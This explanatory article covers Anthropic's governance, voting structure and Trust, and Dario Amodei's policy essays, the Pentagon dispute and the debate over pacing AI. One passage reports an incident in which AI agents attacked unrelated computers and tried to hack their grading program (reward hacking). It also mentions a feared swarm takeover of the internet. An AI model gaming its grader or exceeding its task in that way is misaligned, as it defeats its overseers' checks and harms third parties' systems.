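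Every two weeks Amodei talks the staff through a document of three or four pages. He covers Anthropic's models and products, the rest of the industry, and world politics as it relates to AI. The talks are called "Dario Vision Quest", a name he says he tried to resist because it made him sound as if he were going off to smoke peyote. Between talks he writes a great deal on Slack, often in reply to questions or staff surveys. He told Patel that he tries to say what he thinks and to avoid "corpo speak".

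Some of Amodei's memos to staff have leaked. In July 2025 Wired published one in which he said that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, even though this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He set out the arguments against the decision and accepted many of them, but went ahead. In another memo, leaked in March 2026 during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, he accused OpenAI of lying about its own Pentagon contract. He later apologised for the tone. Writing this frankly depends on staff keeping the memos private, which becomes less likely as their number grows.

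### Who approves a new model?

Amodei's influence over most decisions is hard to trace from outside. New model releases are an exception, because Anthropic has published its procedure for them in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable.

The October 2024 version of the policy sets out the steps most clearly. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. If they think the model falls well short of the danger level, they write a report arguing for that conclusion and recommending what to do about release. The report goes to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who make the final decision. Before releasing the model, they must send their decision, the report and any feedback on it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body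 of outside trustees who choose most of the directors. Neither the board nor the Trust has to approve the release, but the board must approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the Trust.

Kaplan succeeded McCandlish as responsible scaling officer that month, so both people making the decision were founders. Joshua Achiam's 2018 objection to letting the head of research police research applies here too. The 2024 procedure lets outsiders read the decision before it takes effect, but Achiam wanted outsiders involved in making it.

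Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, dropping the promise to hold back a model whenever the required safeguards were not ready and introducing regular risk reports. Under the new version, the Trust can ask for an outside review of these reports, approves the choice of reviewers, and receives regular safety briefings. The trustees still have no vote on a release and have to act through the board to stop one.

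### Who holds the votes?

The voting rules come from the S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. A month earlier, it was asking existing shareholders to approve a new class of stock that would give the founders control of most shareholder votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic now has five classes of stock. The table combines information from the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

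| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, never more than 49.9 per cent together | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1 per cent on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
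| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on shareholder proposals and on the election of every director the Trust does not choose. The founders would therefore win even if every Class A stockholder voted against them, and issuing more Class A stock would not change that.

Amodei does not control this share himself. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that he is one of seven members of Founder LLC, and any four can decide how it votes. He and his sister would therefore need two more founders to agree with them. If no majority of the seven agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so the public decides the outcome. For example, if the Class A votes divide 60 to 40, the founders' votes do too.

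The founders' financial stakes are much smaller than their voting power. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Lichtenberg mentions a block of 846.8 million shares that makes up about 5 per cent of the company, which implies that each founder owns around 1.4 per cent and all seven own about 10 per cent. An earlier report, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, put Amodei's stake at about 2 per cent. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which would not reduce their control because the Class F votes do not depend on how much other stock they own. Amodei's pay for 2025 was nearly $18 million, according to a Reuters story that Ya Libnan carried as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026).

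The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. In 2023, the Trust was to choose one of the board's five directors at first and eventually three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It can now choose four of seven. Shortly before the listing, the directors it had chosen were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its fourth seat was empty. The other directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

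### What happens if the founders and the Trust disagree?

If Amodei and Kaplan decide to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous, the trustees can't forbid it themselves. The S-1 gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They have to persuade the four directors they chose. If all four agree, they outvote the other three and can halt the release or dismiss Amodei. If one of them sides with the founders, the founders win 4 to 3. The trustees can then replace that director, but the model may be released before they do.

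The founders' 50.1 per cent decides shareholder votes, but it does not help them at this stage because shareholders elect neither the chief executive nor the Trust's directors. On paper, a determined Trust with a full set of directors could overrule the founders.

The Trust can lose its board majority when a single seat is empty. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had still not replaced him on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026). For about five months, the board therefore had three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, although the Trust had the right to a majority. Under the company's certificate of incorporation at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei would have won a 3–3 split over releasing a model. He presumably could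 not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would not have removed him.

The founders may also be able to undo a defeat, since Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. In a long conflict, both sides would therefore need the staff's support. Such support decided OpenAI's crisis in 2023. The directors had the right to fire Altman, but nearly all of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within days he was back and the directors who had opposed him were leaving. Amodei spends a third of his time on culture, including talks and memos, so the staff would likely side with him, whether or not that is why he does it.

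Delaware law normally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger. If public shareholders wanted to sell the company this way, the Trust could block the sale through its directors, and the founders could block it with Class F.

The balance of power will shift as founders leave. Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, explains that the board then divides into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Companies once used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board in one year. The Trust's power has no end date, so the Trust would become the strongest body in the company.

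### Is the Trust a safety check?

Anthropic describes the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Mowshowitz thinks it looks more designed for good corporate governance than for AI safety, and the trustees' backgrounds support his view. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is a former managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator on whose forums Amodei was active in 2010. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. The fifth seat is empty. All four trustees can judge evidence and stand up to powerful people, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did make his career in that field, and worked with Amodei on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"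 and on learning from human preferences. He left the Trust in 2024 for a US government post.

The trustees' lack of expertise matters because they would have to overrule specialists on a technical question, at short notice, with a lot of money at stake. Outside reviewers can partly make up for this, but the trustees would still have to recognise that a review was needed.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had pointed out earlier that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, under terms that no outsider had seen. loops found nothing in the certificate of incorporation that lets other shareholders override the Trust, and noted that converting its special stock requires the Trust's consent. Any way of dissolving the Trust would have to be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still secret in early October, as was a voting agreement that might restrict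 whom the trustees can appoint. The Wall Street Journal also complained about secrecy, in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

Other critics think shareholders have too little power. Wise finds it worrying that only seven people hold a majority, especially when four are enough. KSL reports that Nasdaq rules would normally require the committee that nominates directors to be independent, but Anthropic is using an exemption to put Daniela Amodei on it. Those directors are responsible for judging her brother Dario's performance, though the Trust picks most of them.

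The law professor Jesse Fried objects in general to independent bodies that guard a company's mission. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it, and that board's decision to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory led several US states to sell almost $1 billion of pension holdings. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it cost Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. The same is true of Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors. But the Ben & Jerry's board opposed sales that Unilever's managers wanted to make, whereas Anthropic told its investors before they bought that it might put its public purpose ahead of their returns.

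Anthropic bases its case for founder control on that purpose, arguing in the S-1 that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Ordinary shareholders could vote out directors who delayed a profitable model, and $900.9 billion of commitments would give them a reason to. Class F protects the founders' seats from such a vote, and shareholders can't vote out the directors in the Trust's seats anyway. Founder control is also common. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These returns may reassure investors, but they don't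 show whether founders make safer decisions.

Protection from shareholders also does not restrain the founders. If Amodei wants to release a dangerous model, only the Trust's directors can formally stop him, and their power depends on the staff accepting a decision to remove him. Some outside critics have therefore proposed that Amodei tell employees in advance that he would not fight his removal and that they should not fight it for him.

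## What has Amodei argued in public as chief executive, and how have others answered?

In July 2023, four months after Anthropic released Claude, Amodei testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon can't be found with a search engine, that language models could already supply a few of these steps, though unreliably, and that they might supply all of them in two or three years. He asked Congress to secure the supply of AI chips, require tests of new models and pay for research on how to test them.

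Amodei did not ask for a slowdown in 2023, although an open letter that March had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He still thinks a pause made little sense then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Using them to learn how to control dangerous models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

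### The case for staying ahead

In October 2024 Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay on what AI could do if nothing went badly wrong. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, and asked how much faster science would go. He accepted that more intelligence would not remove every delay, because cells grow at their own speed and trials need patients, but still estimated that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. The estimate is a personal judgement, and anyone who thinks clinical trials are the main bottleneck will expect a much smaller speed-up.

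The essay also argued that a coalition of democracies should get powerful AI first, keep rivals short of chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that nobody could win such a race because nobody knew how to control powerful AI.

Amodei returned to chips in January 2025 to defend US export controls, which many people thought had failed after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. He thought DeepSeek's costs roughly fit the rate at which costs were falling everywhere, and that cheaper training leads companies to buy more chips because each chip yields more capability. He expected AI that surpassed nearly all humans to need millions of chips, so he thought controls could still determine whether China built it at the same time as the US. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips,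 says the controls mainly help Chinese chip makers by removing their strongest competitor. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticises the wider plan to isolate autocracies as Cold War logic.

### Jobs, and a 25 per cent chance

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. According to LongPort, he repeated the jobs forecast in January 2026 and predicted that the economy might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year. Displaced farm workers could once move to factories, but Amodei thinks AI can substitute for human labour in general and is improving too fast for people to adapt.

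Huang said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and argued that companies that become more productive tend to hire more people. He also accused Amodei of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that an outrageous lie. Amodei's jobs forecast is hard to check because it covers only what "could" happen, and the forecast period runs until May 2030.

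That September Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. He did not define the phrase, which may cover more than human extinction. He also doesn't regard the number as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and says the right choices can make the risks very small.

### "The Adolescence of Technology"

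Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared on 26 January 2026. In "Machines of Loving Grace" he had described a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks, and he now turned to the risks themselves. He worried most about biological weapons, but also about cyberattacks, armed drone swarms and a dictatorship that uses AI to watch everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

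According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei thought that "doomerism", often expressed in language that resembled religion, had peaked in 2023 and 2024, but that the world was now much closer to real danger. His remedies were still restrained, and Lawfare notes that he repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies not working at the frontier.

One dispute about the essay was over whether AI systems will tend to seek power. Amodei said that pessimists tacitly assumed a model would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas real models are messier. A critic replied in the discussion under *On the Adolescence of Technology* that this was a carefully argued conclusion, not an assumption. By September of that year, Amodei himself was describing a swarm of AI agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", which somewhat supports the critic's view.

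Quartz read the essay partly as an effort to position Anthropic in the market. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the risks are real. A month later, Amodei had to decide whether to keep one of his stated limits if it meant losing the US government as a customer.

### The Pentagon dispute

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei accepted nearly all military uses but refused two: mass surveillance of people inside the United States, and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

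Amodei argued that limiting surveillance to "lawful" uses was too weak a restriction, because officials can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, though he didn't rule out such weapons forever.

The Pentagon answered that it had no plans to do either thing, and that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military action. This is a serious argument, especially against Amodei, who says society must have a say in how people use AI. But Anthropic was not stopping the Pentagon from buying another company's model.

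Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 27 February 2026 to agree and threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The label is meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on military systems, and it would stop contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Hegseth also threatened to use emergency powers to force Anthropic to cooperate. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since together they implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. He refused the day before the deadline. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the label, and OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon.

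Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's order and the label. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The other case challenged the Pentagon's use of a second law to apply the label. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label under that law while it considered the case, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies. By early June the dispute showed signs of resolution, according to *What's Happening Now*.

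### Why did Amodei change his mind about slowing down?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared governments to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (The Context, 2026) reports that he had kept earlier requests modest because lawmakers judged AI by what it could do at the time. He now thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had made the danger undeniable. Anthropic also called for a pause in June. Scientific American noted that this came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares, and quoted a sceptic who said that Elon Musk would never slow down.

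On 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted a slower pace for two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program grading them, which was reward hacking on a larger scale. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

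He also had an answer to his old objection to a pause. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two would now be useful. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
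- Democratic governments seek a deal with China and other authoritarian states, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the call. The best argument for their position is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others, while a common limit harms each of them much less. But their support required little of them as long as no rule existed.

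In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to Trump, asked why companies needed Washington's permission to slow down. One reason is that rivals who agree to hold back products may be breaking competition law. Sacks also calls Amodei's plans "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes the rules to protect itself. His strongest point is that Anthropic can easily afford audits and lawyers, while small companies and independent developers can't. Amodei's answer is to apply the rules only at the frontier, which protects small companies today but could still discourage them from trying to catch up.

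The essay made Amodei, a former biophysicist, the public face of AI in America. *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes 72 hours in late September that began with a memo circulating at the White House that attacked him as an effective altruist. *Saturday Night Live* then portrayed him as barely able to finish a sentence without saying that AI would kill everyone, and Trump invited him to a private dinner. Even Amodei's allies find it frustrating that he calls for a slowdown while presenting Anthropic as the best company to lead. A month later, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI leaders in general.

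### The leaked bill and the November proposal

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

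Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, gives the most detailed criticism of the draft bill. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court. The draft told the court to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of letting it go ahead. It also overrode state laws on frontier AI and barred states from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft had made him "viscerally angry", because it probably made dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law. Hashim does credit the draft with good rules on companies' security, and sees it as the work of a company that a hostile government had recently attacked. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had given it a real reason to want judges involved.

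In June, Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. So the draft did not reverse Anthropic's position on state laws, but it offered states a weak law in exchange. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it.

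Amodei published Part 2 on 30 November, with a stricter proposal. The differences from the leaked draft are large.

| | Leaked draft, October | Part 2, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators who register with the government, with no licence | Government agencies or evaluators they license |
| Blocking a model | By court order, for listed catastrophic risks | By a defined administrative process, for unacceptable risks, including models used only inside a company |
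| State laws | Federal law overrides those on frontier AI | States may go further in most areas |

Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, report serious incidents, and allow embedded evaluators, as Stanton (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A "speed limit" would stop a much stronger model from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Finally, the law would moderate how fast the whole industry advances, which is the least developed part of the plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules.

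Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass.

Amodei did not explain the October draft until 7 December. He said he had not read it, his staff had gone further than he intended, and the wording on state laws was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He maintained that Anthropic's position had not changed and said he would join the lobbying himself. The explanation is plausible for a chief executive who delegates so much, but it also means Anthropic lobbied Congress on his main public cause with a text he had not read.

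### Did Anthropic really delay its next model?

Part 2 also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if progress is too slow. Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future ones.

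These reports all rest on Amodei's essay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't tell from a start date, but the embedded evaluators could answer the question if Anthropic lets them publish what they find. If the delay is real, it weakens Anthropic's competitive position, because Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

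### Is he inconsistent?

The best evidence for the charge is the S-1, which Anthropic filed six weeks after the September essay. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but would pace its progress only if the whole industry did. He also concludes that Anthropic's core business plan was "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it expected to lose to its rivals without it. In September Amodei had written that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

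The essays and the S-1 are consistent about acting alone. Amodei never promised to slow down unilaterally, and the six-week delay went slightly beyond what investors had been told to expect. The essays and the S-1 are harder to reconcile on recursive self-improvement. Amodei distinguishes AI that speeds up human researchers, which every leading company already uses, from full self-improvement without people, which he wants the law to prevent. "Closing the loop" sounds like the second. Warning that a race is dangerous is compatible with warning that losing it would be ruinous, and a limit on everyone would remove much of the worry about losing. But Anthropic told investors that its business depends on something Amodei tells the public it may be wrong to do. Mowshowitz also thinks the S-1 understates the danger.

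Amodei's general answer is what he calls a "race to the top". He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued for staying in the race by assuming that things go well 80 per cent of the time if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and 60 per cent if someone else does. Stopping alone then looks like a mistake, but Anthropic may not come first. If its chance is one in three, staying in raises the overall odds only from 60 to about 67 per cent, and that gain disappears if Anthropic's presence speeds up the race enough to lower the odds by seven points whoever comes first. Amodei has not published an estimate of that reduction.

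Those who want a full pause doubt that the higher figure is realistic for anyone. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a race to match them would not be worth the risk. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has advised people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Supporters of a pause also argue that training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much power that governments could detect violations, and that nobody has yet seriously offered China a deal.

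Amodei calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that it would delay cures and might let authoritarian states build AI first, and he believes careful companies can build it safely. He says Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind, and he wants to protect that lead by blocking China's access to chips and foreign data centres and by stopping its companies from training on American models' outputs. Later, in December, he said that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, according to EconoTimes.
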